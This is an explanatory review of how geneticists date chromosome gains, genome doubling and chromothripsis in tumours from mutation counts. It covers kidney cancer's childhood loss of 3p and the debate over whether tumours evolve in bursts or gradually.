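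### Counting mutations on duplicated chromosomes

Cells acquire single-letter mutations throughout life, most of them harmless. Suppose each copy of a chromosome acquires *r* mutations a year. Let *T* be the patient's age when a cell duplicated the chromosome, and *A* the patient's age when the tumour's most recent common ancestor arose. Geneticists count only clonal mutations, which all the sampled cells share. Let *n*₂ be the number of these found on two copies of the chromosome, and *n*₁ the number found on only one.

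When a cell goes from two copies of a chromosome to three, it duplicates the chromosome from one parent only. The *rT* mutations already on that chromosome end up on two copies, while the *rT* mutations on the other parent's chromosome stay on one. Between *T* and *A*, each of the three copies acquires another *r*(*A* − *T*) mutations, each found on only one copy. In a genome doubling, the cell duplicates both parents' chromosomes, so all the earlier mutations end up on two copies, and four copies acquire later mutations.

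| Event | *n*₂ | *n*₁ | *n*₁ + 2*n*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, from two copies to three | *rT* | *rT* + 3*r*(*A* − *T*) | 3*rA* |
| Doubling, from two copies to four | 2*rT* | 4*r*(*A* − *T*) | 4*rA* |

The last column counts each duplicated mutation twice, because it is on two copies. The total equals *rA* times the number of copies, since every copy has a history going back to the fertilised egg and has gained *r* mutations a year throughout. Dividing by this total removes the unknown rate:

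- For a gain from two copies to three, *T*/*A* = 3*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + 2*n*₂).
- For a doubling from two copies to four, *T*/*A* = 2*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + 2*n*₂).

Suppose a tumour has three copies of a chromosome, with 10 mutations that each appear on two copies and 190 that appear on only one, and its common ancestor arose when the patient was 56. Then *T*/*A* is 30/210, or one seventh, so the gain happened at age 8. These counts fit a steady rate of 1.25 mutations a year on each copy. In the first eight years, the chromosome that is later duplicated acquires 10 mutations, and the other parent's chromosome acquires another 10. The three copies then acquire 180 more in total over the next 48 years.

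An early date is based on few mutations, so chance can shift it considerably. *The somatic mutation landscape of normal gastric epithelium*, which dates duplications in healthy stomach lining, accounts for this with a Poisson test, a standard way to judge how much a count could vary by chance. For a count of 10, the plausible range is about 5 to 18, so the gain in the example could have happened between the ages of 4 and 14.

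Geneticists also have to work out which mutations are on two copies, using the share of reads (the short stretches of DNA that a sequencing machine reports) that contain each mutation. If a sample consists entirely of tumour cells with three copies of a chromosome, a mutation on two copies should appear in about 67% of the reads, and a mutation on one copy in about 33%. Healthy cells lower both figures. Gerstung, Jolly and colleagues (2020), in *The evolutionary history of 2,658 cancers*, give the expected share as *mρ* / [2(1 − *ρ*) + *Cρ*], where *m* is the number of copies with the mutation, *C* is the tumour's copy number and *ρ* is the share of tumour cells in the sample. If 70% of the cells are tumour cells, the shares fall to 52% and 26%. With only a few dozen reads at each position, the two groups can overlap, so *Evolutionary characterization of whole-genome doubling across human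 cancers* (2026) gives each mutation a probability of having come before or after the doubling.

### One date across many chromosomes

When a genome doubles, the cell duplicates every chromosome at once, so every chromosome should give the same value of *T*/*A*, apart from counting errors. Separate gains would usually have different dates. If ten chromosomes were gained independently, each at a random point in the tumour's history, the chance of all ten dates falling within a tenth of that history would be about one in 100 million.

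This test still works if the cell loses chromosomes after doubling. If one of four copies is lost, its mutations are lost too, and the remaining three copies have the pattern of a simple gain, so the formula for three copies gives the date of the doubling. A chromosome that lost one parent's version before the doubling gives the same date, although it has only two copies afterwards.

*The Life History of 21 Breast Cancers* used this uniformity to identify genome doubling in ten tumours. The doubling generally happened late, after more than half of the clonal mutations had accumulated. Large gains of individual chromosomes began after at least 15–20% of the mutations had accumulated. In many tumours the gains then continued steadily, so these tumours had both a single doubling and a series of separate gains.

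Matching dates alone don't prove that a genome doubled, because a faulty cell division can add several chromosomes at once without doubling the rest. Geneticists therefore also compare how many copies of each chromosome came from each parent. Gerstung and colleagues found that gains had similar dates in 468 of 815 tumours with a nearly normal number of chromosomes, 61% more often than expected by chance.

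The dates are also too imprecise to show that everything happened in one division. The error for a single chromosome can be several years. Combining the counts from many chromosomes reduces the error, but two faulty divisions a month apart would still look simultaneous.

Regions with more copies are harder to date because they can have more than one history. *The history of chromosomal instability in genome doubled tumors* gives the example of a doubled tumour with three copies of one parent's version and two of the other's. The simplest explanation is that the genome doubled and the cell then gained one copy, but the cell could also have gained a copy first, doubled to four copies and two, and then lost one of the four. The gain comes after the doubling in the first history and before it in the second, so choosing the history with the fewest steps can give the wrong date.

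### A chromosome arm lost in childhood

Kidney cancer provides the clearest case of a dated catastrophe. In more than 90% of patients with clear cell renal cell carcinoma, the most common type, the tumour has lost one copy of 3p, the short arm of chromosome 3. The lost stretch always includes four tumour suppressor genes, including VHL. In most patients, a mutation then disables the remaining copy of VHL.

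Geneticists cannot normally date a loss this way, because it leaves no duplicated mutations to count. Mitchell and colleagues dated one indirectly in *Timing the Landmark Events* (2018). Many of the tumours had gained part of the long arm of chromosome 5 (5q) in the same event as the loss, so the date of the gain was also the date of the loss.

The researchers sequenced 128 biopsies from 36 patients and analysed the 95, from 33 patients, that contained enough tumour cells. They could locate the break on 3p in 30 tumours. In 13 of these, rearrangements joined 3p to 5q, and 12 of these 13 had lost 3p and gained 5q. Two of the 13 had a simple join between the chromosomes, and the other 11 had clusters of 5 to 30 rearrangements that met the criteria for chromothripsis.

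The dating works only if the loss and the gain happened together, and the arrangement of the fragments supports this. The shattering always overlapped the join between the two chromosomes. If a simple join had come first, later shattering could have affected any part of the new chromosome. Many of the fragments also connected 3p to 5q. If the chromosomes had shattered before they joined, nearly all the fragments would have rejoined within their own chromosome.

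Mitchell and colleagues converted mutations into years by comparing the number of mutations in each subclone with the patient's age. The number rose by about 87 a year (95% confidence interval 80 to 94). The rate varied between patients (standard deviation 17 a year), so they estimated it separately for each one. They could detect mutations in 5.3 billion letters of DNA, so 87 a year is about 1.6 a year on one copy of a 100-million-letter stretch. If that copy were duplicated when the patient was ten, about 16 mutations would be duplicated with it.

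Dating the common ancestor requires a family tree of the tumour's cells. If a tumour splits into two subclones halfway through its history, each branch then acquires as many mutations as the trunk, so only a third of all mutations are clonal. A simple count would place the common ancestor a third of the way through the history instead of halfway. The researchers avoided this error by reconstructing the tree from several biopsies and measuring along its branches.

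For most of the patients whose tumours could be dated, the joint loss of 3p and gain of 5q happened in childhood or adolescence, 30 to 50 years before diagnosis. The shattering may have taken only a few cell divisions. The tumour cells' common ancestor arose much later, between early adulthood and late middle age. The usual order therefore seems to be the loss of 3p, a wait of years or decades, and then one or more further driver mutations that start the tumour's growth.

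In one patient, K104, however, the chromothripsis dated to almost the same time as the common ancestor, which suggests that the cell whose chromosomes shattered was itself the common ancestor. Every sampled cell in this tumour also had mutations in VHL and in TERT, a gene that helps cells maintain their telomeres. Those mutations must then have come before the chromothripsis. Chromothripsis can thus be the first step in one patient and one of the last steps before the tumour expands in another.

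These dates come from a minority of the tumours, because the researchers could date a loss of 3p only when a gain accompanied it. They found similar dates in kidney tumours from patients with von Hippel-Lindau disease, an inherited condition in which one copy of VHL is faulty from birth. Rearrangements of 3p and 5q appeared in 15 of 38 of these tumours, and most of the datable events again fell in childhood or adolescence. A patient without the inherited disease had also lost 3p and gained part of chromosome 9 in childhood. Gains of 5q that were separate from the loss of 3p occurred at a much wider range of ages, so the loss of 3p, rather than the gain of 5q, seems to be what tends to come early.

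In a 2026 experiment, Dahiya and colleagues cut chromosome 3p once in healthy human kidney cells. Losing the arm put the cells at a disadvantage at first, but they later gained 5q, which reduced the disadvantage. In a tumour with that history, the date of the 5q gain would give only the latest possible date for the loss of 3p. The gain can still date the loss in tumours where a single set of rearrangements produced both changes, but not every 5q gain in kidney cancer can be used this way.

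### The few hundred cells at risk

Most people never develop kidney cancer, even if some of their cells lose 3p in childhood. Mitchell and colleagues proposed that this is because few cells with the loss can start a tumour, and each of those is very unlikely to acquire the VHL mutation it needs. They estimated the number of these cells by comparing inherited and non-inherited kidney cancer.

People with von Hippel-Lindau disease already have a faulty VHL gene in every cell, and 70–80% of them develop kidney cancer by the age of 60. In people without the inherited fault, the cell line that forms the tumour must lose 3p, then gain a VHL mutation, and then grow into a tumour. The researchers assumed that the inherited and non-inherited cancers differ only in the wait for the VHL mutation. That wait depends on how many cells have lost 3p and how often a VHL mutation occurs in each.

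From the gene's sequence and the mutation rate in the tumours, they calculated that a cell acquires a suitable VHL mutation about 2.1 times per million years. With a million cells at risk, about two would acquire such a mutation each year, and ordinary kidney cancer would be almost as common as the inherited form and appear almost as early. With 300 cells, the chance would be about one in 1,600 a year, or 3% over 50 years. The lifetime risk of the disease is lower, at 1–2%. In the model, diagnosis comes another 15 to 30 years after the loss of VHL, so some people who acquire the mutation would die of other causes first.

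The model's best estimate was a few hundred cells. They could belong to several clones, and the researchers think that probably all adults have some. Nobody counted the cells directly, and the estimate assumes that their number stays roughly constant after 3p is lost, that the loss comes before the VHL mutation, and that each stage takes the same time in both forms of the disease. The second assumption appears to be false for K104. The estimate would be too low if ordinary tumours took longer to grow than inherited ones, because the model would count the extra time as waiting for the VHL mutation.

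### When tumours double their genomes

Gerstung and colleagues extended the method to 2,778 samples from 2,658 patients with 38 types of cancer. One kidney tumour in their survey had the same early gain of 5q seen in the patients above, followed much later by a genome doubling. The later gains all dated to about the same time, whatever their copy number.

Across 2,116 samples with suitable gains, the median gain occurred after 60% of the clonal mutations had accumulated, but the timing varied widely, with the middle half of gains falling between 10% and 87%. In glioblastoma, a brain cancer, gains of chromosomes 7, 19 or 20 consistently occurred within the first 10% of clonal mutations. Often fewer than three of about 600 mutations on chromosome 7 had occurred before it was duplicated. The researchers calculated that this gain happened within the first 6 to 39 cell divisions of the lineage,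 possibly before birth. In lung cancers and melanomas, most gains were late.

Genome doubling usually came in the middle of the sequence. TP53 mutations were typically among the earliest events, as expected from the p53 barrier. In bowel cancer, doubling followed several driver mutations. In cancers of the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, it often came after the cells had lost one copy of many chromosomes.

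The researchers converted these positions to years for 569 cancers that had enough suitable mutations. They estimated that doubling had occurred several years before diagnosis, and possibly a decade or more before it in some cancer types. In ovarian cancer, the median interval was over ten years, and the doubling could have happened at any time during a woman's reproductive life. They measured the interval from the doubling that nearly all of a tumour's cells share to the last subclone they could detect, which they treated as close to diagnosis. The interval does not start from the later doublings that McPherson and colleagues found on separate branches.

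The timing is very different in other cancers. *Genomic landscape of adult testicular germ cell tumours* reports doubling in 56 of 57 testicular tumours, after a median of only about nine mutations, and seven tumours had none before it. The doubling probably occurred before birth, decades before most of these adults developed cancer, except in three tumours where it came much later. One of those three had acquired about 375 mutations first.

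The survey placed the common ancestor only months to years before the last detectable subclone in most cancers, whereas the kidney study found gaps that could last decades. Sampling may explain part of the difference. Researchers who take only one piece of a tumour date the common ancestor of that piece, which may have lived long after the ancestor of the whole tumour. The kidney study usually had several pieces from each patient.

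### If mutations accumulate faster in a tumour

The formulas measure time in mutations, so converting the result into years requires an assumption about the mutation rate. If the rate rises late in a tumour's development, the last few years produce a disproportionate share of the mutations, and earlier events seem older than they are.

The size of the error depends on when the event happened. In the worked example, the gain came one seventh of the way through the mutations, and a constant rate put it at age 8. Suppose instead that the rate was five times higher in the last 15 years before the common ancestor arose at 56. The first 41 years then contribute 41 years' worth of mutations at the normal rate, and the last 15 contribute 75, for a total of 116. One seventh of that puts the gain at about age 17, still in adolescence. An event halfway through the mutations would move from age 28 to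 44, and the interval between it and the common ancestor would shrink from 28 years to 12. Genome doubling often falls in this middle range, so its dates are more sensitive to acceleration than those of the kidney catastrophes.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the assumption by allowing the mutation rate to increase with age. The model fitted no better, and the estimated age at which 3p was lost rose by less than a year. They also allowed for a hidden period before diagnosis, when new mutations would be in too few cells to detect, and this did not make the dates any later. Nearly all the mutations came from two processes that also act steadily in healthy tissue, and they found no sign of the processes that often accelerate mutation in other tumours.

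Allowing the mutation rate to rise with a patient's age does not directly test whether it rises when a cell becomes cancerous, which can happen at any age. If every tumour had added a large batch of mutations late in its development, a line fitted to the data would start above zero mutations at birth. The study's more informative result is that adding such a starting amount did not improve the fit. With only 33 patients, a moderate late acceleration could still have gone unnoticed, but the example above suggests that only a very large one would move most of these events out of childhood and adolescence.

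The problem is worse in a survey of many cancers, because the processes that cause mutations change over time. Gerstung and colleagues found that the mix of mutation types had changed in 40% of samples. Mutations from tobacco smoke were more prominent early in lung cancer, so counting every mutation would make later events look later than they were. Mutations from the APOBEC enzymes tended to increase, which would have the opposite effect.

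The researchers therefore counted only one type of mutation, in which the letter C changes to T before a G. These changes arise mainly from spontaneous chemical decay of the DNA, so their rate should depend less on smoking or faulty repair. Even this rate seemed to rise in cancers, by a factor of between one and ten. The researchers estimated the increase by comparing samples taken from the same patients at diagnosis and relapse. If a patient is diagnosed at 60 with 600 of these mutations, an average of ten a year, and a relapse two years later has 100 new ones, or 50 a year, the rate has increased fivefold.

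On this basis they assumed a fivefold acceleration for most cancers, 2.5-fold for brain cancers and 7.5-fold for ovarian cancer. Because they did not know when the acceleration began, they simulated different start times within the 15 years before diagnosis. When they repeated the dating with accelerations from none to twentyfold, the median interval in ovarian cancer stayed above ten years even in the most extreme case. That makes an early doubling likely, but the correction still depends on tumours that returned after treatment, whose mutation rate may differ from that of untreated tumours.

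Researchers have since improved how they choose mutations more than how they estimate the mutation rate. *Metastasis-related genomic aberrations and evolutionary trajectory in uveal melanoma*, a 2026 study of an eye cancer, weights each mutation by the probability that it came from a steady, clock-like process. Suppose such processes cause 60% of a tumour's mutations, and 5% of those have a certain pair of neighbouring DNA letters. If 1% of the remaining 40% have the same neighbours, a mutation with those neighbours has an 88% chance of being clock-like and counts as 0.88 of a mutation.

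The 2026 study of doubling across cancers uses a related method, HRDTimer, for tumours that have lost an important means of repairing broken DNA. This loss leaves a distinctive set of extra mutations. HRDTimer separates these from the clock-like mutations to estimate when the repair defect began, and the study compares that date with the date of the doubling.

Neither method measures how fast clock-like mutations accumulated in a particular patient. *APOBEC affects tumor evolution and age at onset of lung cancer* (2025) dated the common ancestors of 151 tumours using a fivefold acceleration taken from earlier work. If the true acceleration differs between patients, some of those dates will be wrong by years, even though the mutation counts are accurate.

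Researchers can infer the order of some events without knowing the mutation rate. When a patient's tumour has both doubled and undoubled regions, *Evolutionary characterization of whole-genome doubling across human cancers* compares the losses of heterozygosity in each. A loss present in both kinds of region probably came before the doubling, and one found only in doubled regions probably came after it. This comparison does not show how many years separated the events.

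### Thyroid cancers after Chornobyl

Geneticists can rarely check their dates against an event of known date. The Chornobyl nuclear accident of 1986 provides a partial check, because it exposed many children to radioactive iodine, which can cause thyroid cancer. If the radiation started their tumours, patients who were older at the time of the accident should have more clock-like mutations shared by all the cells of their tumour. If the tumours arose for another reason, age at the accident should make no difference.

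*Distinctive molecular features of radiation-induced thyroid cancers* (Karyadi, Bogdanova and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a comparison of tumours with different driver mutations, adjusted for sex and age at diagnosis. In 63 tumours whose driver came from two cleanly repaired breaks, the number of shared clock-like mutations rose by 10.7 for each extra year of age at the accident (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 16.8). The 132 tumours driven by a single-letter mutation in the gene BRAF showed no such increase.

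The researchers used the clock to identify radiation-induced tumours, not to test the clock itself, but they had other evidence that radiation had caused the first group. These tumours made up about half of the cancers in patients with the highest doses and only 4% of those in people born too late to be exposed. The clock-like mutations therefore seem to carry information about when a tumour began. However, the confidence interval is wide and describes a group average, so it is unclear how accurately the mutations can date the start of any one patient's tumour.

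## Whether whole tumours evolve in bursts

Single-cell sequencing suggests that many breast cancers acquire most of their large copy-number changes early, in a short period. The main evidence is the shape of the tumour's family tree, which has a long trunk with few branches. However, gradual evolution can produce the same tree if successful clones repeatedly replace their ancestors. More sensitive methods have also shown that copy number keeps changing as the tumour grows. In prostate and pancreatic cancers, the evidence for bursts comes from rearrangements that seem to have arisen together. Researchers still disagree about whether bursts are a separate phase of evolution or ordinary selection acting on unusually large mutations.

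### Building a family tree from single cells

To learn how a tumour's cells are related, geneticists have to sequence them one at a time. Freezing often bursts a cell's outer membrane but leaves its nucleus intact, so many studies use nuclei, which a machine sorts by DNA content. As in Look-Seq, enzymes have to copy the DNA many times before sequencing. The earliest method covered only about 6% of each cell's genome, according to *Cancer genomics* (Navin, 2014).

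Reading about 6% of a cell's genome is enough to measure copy number, because geneticists only have to divide the genome into thousands of stretches and count the reads from each one. Single-letter mutations are much harder to compare between cells, because if each cell's 6% is random, only about 0.4% of the genome would be read in both. The enzymes that copy the DNA also miss one parent's version at 10–50% of mutation sites, which can hide a mutation or make it seem to be on both chromosomes.

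The table shows a simplified example with six stretches of DNA, a to f.

| Cell | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy cell | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tumour cell 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tumour cell 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tumour cell 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All three tumour cells have lost a copy of b, gained a copy of c and lost a copy of d. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestor already had these changes, so they belong on the trunk of the tree. The changes to a and f each occur in one cell, so they belong on separate branches. A cell that had lost a copy of b but was otherwise normal would branch off partway along the trunk, showing that this loss came before the other two changes.

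Navin's group calculated the distance between each pair of cells, for hundreds of cells, by squaring the difference in copy number at every stretch of the genome, adding the squares and taking the square root. By this measure, tumour cell 1 is √3, or about 1.7, from the healthy cell, and 2 from tumour cell 3. The neighbour-joining algorithm then builds the tree by repeatedly pairing the cells or groups that keep the tree's total length shortest.

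In *Sweepstake evolution revealed by population-genetic analysis of copy-number alterations in single genomes* (2017), Kato, Vasco and colleagues object that nobody had properly confirmed that this distance reflects true ancestry. The distance depends on the size of the changes as well as their number. One deletion covering 100 stretches puts a cell at a distance of 10 from normal, while four deletions of four stretches each put it at a distance of only 4. A trunk can therefore be long because of a few very large changes, such as a genome doubling.

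### Why a long, bare trunk suggests a burst

The tree has no time scale, so the argument for a burst depends on comparing the trunk with the branches. Suppose the trunk has 60 copy-number changes and each sampled cell has two more. At a steady rate, the trunk would have taken 30 times as long to form as the branches. If the cells' common ancestor lived three years before the operation, the trunk would have taken 90 years, which is impossible in most patients, so the changes must have arisen faster on the trunk. But if the common ancestor lived only one year before the operation, the trunk would have taken 30 years, and a steady rate would be possible.

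The absence of cells along the trunk is further evidence for a burst, since slow change should produce a series of intermediate clones, some of which might survive. The strength of this evidence depends on how many cells the researchers sequence. With 83 cells from a tumour, they have about a 43% chance of missing an intermediate clone that makes up 1% of the tumour, and about a 1% chance of missing one that makes up 5%.

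### The first breast cancer trees

Navin, Kendall and colleagues made the first trees of this kind in *Tumour evolution inferred by single-cell sequencing* (2011), using 100 cells from each of two patients with breast cancer. One tumour contained three distinct subpopulations, which had probably expanded one after another. In the other patient, a single expansion had formed the breast tumour and seeded a liver metastasis. The cells within each subpopulation were very similar, and they found few intermediates. They concluded that tumours grow by "punctuated clonal expansions" rather than gradually.

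Both tumours also contained many "pseudodiploid" cells, which had close to the normal amount of DNA but various copy-number changes. *Novel insights into breast cancer copy number genetic heterogeneity* reports such cells in all four breast cancer subtypes it examined. They did not share the copy-number changes of the main tumour clones, which makes them less likely to be surviving intermediates. Some had changes typical of breast cancer, such as an extra copy of the long arm of chromosome 1. The researchers suspect that the cells come from unstable normal breast tissue, but they would need to sequence more of them and look at their single-letter mutations to be sure.

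Navin's group then developed a method that could also detect single-letter mutations. They chose nuclei that had already copied their DNA for division, which doubled the starting material, and covered more than 90% of the genome. Navin describes the results from two patients, one with a tumour that had oestrogen receptors and one with triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive type without oestrogen or progesterone receptors or high levels of the protein HER2. In both tumours, copy number had changed early and then stayed stable, while single-letter mutations had continued to accumulate and differed widely between cells. The group confirmed many of the rare mutations with a separate, much more accurate sequencing method.

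This difference is stronger evidence than a bare trunk alone. If both kinds of mutation arose at steady rates, the same share of each should lie on the trunk, however recently the common ancestor lived. A takeover by one clone would remove the earlier branches for both kinds, so it would not explain the difference. The rate of at least one kind must have changed, unless the methods missed more of one kind than the other. In the triple-negative tumour, the group used a model to estimate that single-letter mutations arose at about 13 times the normal rate, so an increase in these mutations might explain the difference. The group found no raised rate in the other tumour, so a slowdown in copy-number change is the more likely explanation there. These are only two tumours, and the copy-number measurements could not detect very small changes.

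In a later and larger study, *Punctuated copy number evolution and clonal stasis*, Gao and colleagues (2016) sequenced 1,000 cells from 12 patients with triple-negative breast cancer. Each tumour had one to three major subpopulations with a common line of descent, plus a minority of cells that belonged to no clone, including pseudodiploid ones. Mathematical modelling suggested that gradual accumulation of copy-number changes was unlikely to produce these evolutionary trees. The researchers concluded that most of the changes had occurred in short bursts at the earliest stages, after which the clones stayed largely stable.

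### The problem of lost intermediates

The main objection to this conclusion is that successful clones can wipe out their own ancestors. Suppose a lineage gains one large copy-number change a year for 20 years, and each change lets the new clone replace all the other cells. A tumour removed in the 21st year will have all 20 changes in every cell and none of the 19 intermediate clones. Its tree will have a long, bare trunk even though no two changes occurred in the same year.

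The new clone does not need an advantage to take over. *Phylogenetic and phylodynamic approaches to understanding the evolution*, a single-cell study of lung cancer, points out that one set of mutations can replace another by chance if the population is small enough. Early tumour lineages may well stay small for a long time. In *The Life History of 21 Breast Cancers*, the dominant subclones expanded very little until they had accumulated many hundreds to thousands of mutations. A sample would contain few cells from the early part of such a history.

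Single-letter mutations suggest that intermediate cells do disappear. Leighton, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing mutational lineages in breast cancer by multi-patient-targeted single-cell DNA sequencing*, tracked such mutations in 23,526 cells from five triple-negative breast cancers. Three tumours consisted of one main clone, one had two subclones, and one had three. In the tumour with two subclones, six mutations separated one from the other, and the researchers did not find a series of cells with only some of the six. Single-letter mutations usually arise a few at a time, so the intermediate cells had probably existed but had died out or become too rare to detect. In the tumour with three subclones, one step involved 28 mutations. That step is harder to interpret because the tumour showed signs of APOBEC activity, which can produce many mutations in a short time.

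Leighton and colleagues also found that most of the mutations were on the trunk, which seems to conflict with the gradual branching in the earlier two patients. The difference may arise because they first sequenced each tumour in bulk to choose which mutations to track, which would have missed many mutations present in only a few cells.

### A lottery among cells

Kato and colleagues tested whether uneven reproduction could explain the trees from 2011. They avoided the doubtful distance measure by identifying each deletion from its two ends and recording whether each cell had it. The deletions were simpler than they had expected, with breakpoints spread fairly evenly along the chromosomes and more small deletions than large ones, as a simple random process would produce.

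The researchers then used a coalescent model, which traces the lineages of the sampled cells backwards until they merge in a common ancestor. The standard version allows only two lineages to merge at a time, while a multiple-merger model allows many to merge at once, because a single cell sometimes produces a very large share of the next population. Biologists call this sweepstake reproduction, and it occurs in some fish, where a few lucky parents produce most of the surviving young.

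A parameter *β*, between 0 and 2, sets how often multiple mergers happen. The rate at which a particular *m* of *k* lineages merge is B(*m* − *β*, *k* − *m* + *β*) / B(2 − *β*, *β*), where B is the beta function. For three lineages, this gives a total rate of 3*β*/2 for mergers of two and (2 − *β*)/2 for a merger of all three. When *β* is 2, only pairs merge. Kato and colleagues estimated *β* at 1.64, which gives rates of 2.46 and 0.18, so about 7% of the mergers would involve all three lineages. The share is higher when there are more lineages.

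In this model, mutations arise at a steady rate along each lineage, and jumps appear only because the descendants of a few cells repeatedly replace the rest. This leaves groups of similar cells with large genetic gaps between them, so the model can explain missing intermediates without a burst of mutation.

The multiple-merger model fitted the data better than two standard models, one with a constant population and one with a growing population. In a direct comparison, it received essentially all of the probability. A separate test of fit was less decisive, with *p*-values of 0.37 for the multiple-merger model, 0.18 for the constant population and 0.05 for the growing one. This test did not rule out the constant population.

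The fit also used only 23 cells, all from one subpopulation. The researchers chose that subpopulation because it had many deletions and because its tree already looked like the product of multiple mergers. Both reasons make sense for a first test, but the second makes a good fit less surprising. The analysis left out copy-number gains, and in the best fit, 89 of the apparent deletion sites were measurement errors. Most importantly, the disputed intermediates are missing between subpopulations, but the model was fitted to ancestry within one. Kato and colleagues also did not compare their model with one in which mutations arise in bursts. Their result shows that uneven reproduction could also explain the trees, but not that it is a better explanation than a burst.

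Mutation clocks can distinguish a burst from a slow series, at least for gains, even if no intermediate cell survives. When a clone replaces its ancestors, the surviving cells keep the mutations that date each gain on the trunk. The gains clustered in time in many of the tumours that Gerstung and colleagues examined, but continued steadily in many of the 21 breast cancers.

### Change after the burst

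Later work revised the finding that tumours remain stable after an early burst. Minussi and colleagues (2021), in *Breast tumours maintain a reservoir of subclonal diversity during expansion*, sequenced 16,178 cells from eight triple-negative breast cancers and four cell lines, an average of about 1,350 per sample. Navin, who led both this study and the earlier one, said in MD Anderson's *New sequencing approach finds triple-negative breast cancers continue accumulating genetic changes* that the new method could detect very small, previously undetectable differences in copy number.

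Each sample contained 7 to 22 subclones, which formed three to five larger groups. The researchers inferred that the tumours had first acquired TP53 mutations, several losses of heterozygosity and a doubled genome. A limited period of instability followed, after which copy number continued to change as the tumours grew.

An experiment in cell culture supported the last part of this account. Minussi and colleagues grew new populations from single tumour cells, and the descendants of each cell soon differed from one another in copy number. This shows, without reconstructing an evolutionary tree, that tumour cells can keep generating this kind of variation. However, cells may change at a different rate in culture than in a patient.

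In the later account, the large early changes that Gao and colleagues described are still on the trunk of the tree. The account of what came next changed because many of the later changes were too small, or in too few cells, for the earlier method to detect. The period of instability is inferred from the tree, so lost intermediates could still make it look shorter than it was.

Samples taken over time avoid some of this uncertainty. Gardi, Chaubal and colleagues (2024, *Natural History of Germline BRCA1 Mutated and BRCA Wild-type Triple-negative Breast Cancer*) collected 13 tumour samples from three patients, from diagnosis through successive relapses. Each cancer had a single founding clone, contained several clones throughout the disease, and continued to branch. The researchers could observe this later branching directly, but they took their first samples at diagnosis, long after any early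 burst would have ended. All three patients had also received chemotherapy, which can change which clones survive.

### Chained rearrangements in prostate cancer

In prostate cancer, the evidence for bursts comes from how pieces of different chromosomes are joined. In chromoplexy, several chromosomes break and exchange pieces in a chain. For example, chromosomes 1, 2 and 3 might each break once, leaving ends 1a and 1b, 2a and 2b, and 3a and 3b. Repair enzymes might then join 1a to 2b, 2a to 3b, and 3a to 1b. Each end is now joined to a different chromosome, and the cell may have lost almost no DNA, unlike in most chromothripsis.

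The same chain could in theory form in two steps. First, chromosomes 1 and 2 would exchange ends, joining 1a to 2b and 2a to 1b. Later, the join between 2a and 1b would have to break again at the same place and its ends be exchanged with those of chromosome 3. In a cell with six billion letters of DNA, a random break has only about a one-in-three-million chance of falling within 1,000 letters of a given point. Longer chains would need several such coincidences, unless the breaks fell at extremely fragile sites.

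In *Punctuated evolution of prostate cancer genomes* (2013), Baca and colleagues searched for these chains in 57 prostate tumours. Their program looked for breaks that were too close together to be independent, and for deletions that linked one join to the next. It found chains of at least five rearrangements in nearly 90% of the tumours. Some chains had disrupted several cancer genes at once. The researchers proposed that a prostate cancer could acquire much of its damage in a few such events, separated by quieter periods.

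Chains are better evidence than a bare trunk that several changes arose together, because they do not depend on which cells survived. Weinreb and colleagues' measure of simultaneous breaks agreed fairly well with the chains. But a chain does not show how much time passed before or after it formed, or whether the damage made the cells grow faster, and many prostate cancers with a chain grow slowly.

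### The dispute over pancreatic cancer

Pancreatic cancer was long a standard example of stepwise evolution. Pathologists had found small growths in the pancreatic ducts that seemed to be successive stages. In the usual account, a KRAS mutation comes first, followed by the loss of the tumour suppressors CDKN2A, TP53 and SMAD4 in separate steps.

Notta and colleagues challenged this account in 2016 in *A renewed model of pancreatic cancer evolution based on genomic rearrangement patterns*. They sequenced more than 100 pancreatic cancers after removing most of the healthy cells, which are usually numerous enough in these tumours to hide copy-number changes. About two-thirds of the cancers had complex rearrangements of the kind that faulty cell divisions produce. In some, a single event had knocked out several of the classic tumour suppressor genes. The researchers argued that the disease often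 progresses suddenly, which could explain why it spreads so soon and why doctors seldom find it early. They also pointed out that the growths in a patient's ducts do not always belong to the lineage that became the cancer, so they may not be successive stages in its development.

*Precancerous neoplastic cells can move through the pancreatic ductal system* (Makohon-Moore et al., 2018) compared cancers with precancerous growths elsewhere in the same pancreas. Growths that looked independent often came from one ancestral clone, which had spread along the ducts and gained further driver mutations. The researchers estimated that this progression usually took many years, which makes it unlikely that the whole disease typically develops in one jump. Their evidence came largely from small mutations, however, so it does not exclude a chromosomal catastrophe near the end.

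An experiment in mice also pointed to an ordered process. In *Ordered and deterministic cancer genome evolution after p53 loss* (2022), Baslan and colleagues sequenced single cells from mice bred to develop pancreatic cancer. They could identify cells that had just lost their last working copy of the p53 gene, which let them study stages that human samples usually lack. After this loss, the cells accumulated deletions, then doubled their genomes, and then gained extra copies of some regions. This order was repeatable, although each doubling was sudden, and each step corresponded to a visible stage of the disease. The mice began with engineered mutations, so the experiment could not show how the earliest steps happen in people.

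The two accounts are partly compatible, because a pancreatic cell could carry a KRAS mutation for years and then lose several tumour suppressors in one division. Notta and colleagues' evidence for simultaneous loss comes from only some of their tumours, and complex rearrangements elsewhere in the genome do not show that the main drivers were lost together. The remaining disagreement is about how often a catastrophe causes the transition to invasive cancer and how often it occurs in a cell already close to that transition.

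### Heng's two phases

Henry Heng, a geneticist at Wayne State University in Detroit, makes the stronger claim that cancer alternates between two phases. In the punctuated phase, cells reorganise their whole set of chromosomes, and most of the new arrangements fail. In the stepwise phase, one successful arrangement spreads and its descendants change by smaller mutations. Heng regards the order of genes along the chromosomes as a separate kind of inherited information, because it affects how genes work together. He therefore compares a cell with a reorganised genome to a new species, and mutations in individual genes to variation within a species.

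The theory draws on experiments such as those Heng and colleagues reported in 2006 in *Stochastic cancer progression driven by non-clonal chromosome aberrations*. They followed cultured cells from a person with an inherited TP53 mutation as the cells became able to divide indefinitely. During the most unstable period, the chromosomes differed greatly from cell to cell. Later, most cells shared one abnormal set, which changed more slowly.

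Other researchers, including Lagache and colleagues, accept that such periods happen but see no need for a separate theory. They regard a shattered chromosome or a doubled genome as a very large mutation, subject to selection like any other. The review *Genetic and Non-Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cancer Evolution* likewise argues that different modes of evolution can operate at different stages of the same tumour.

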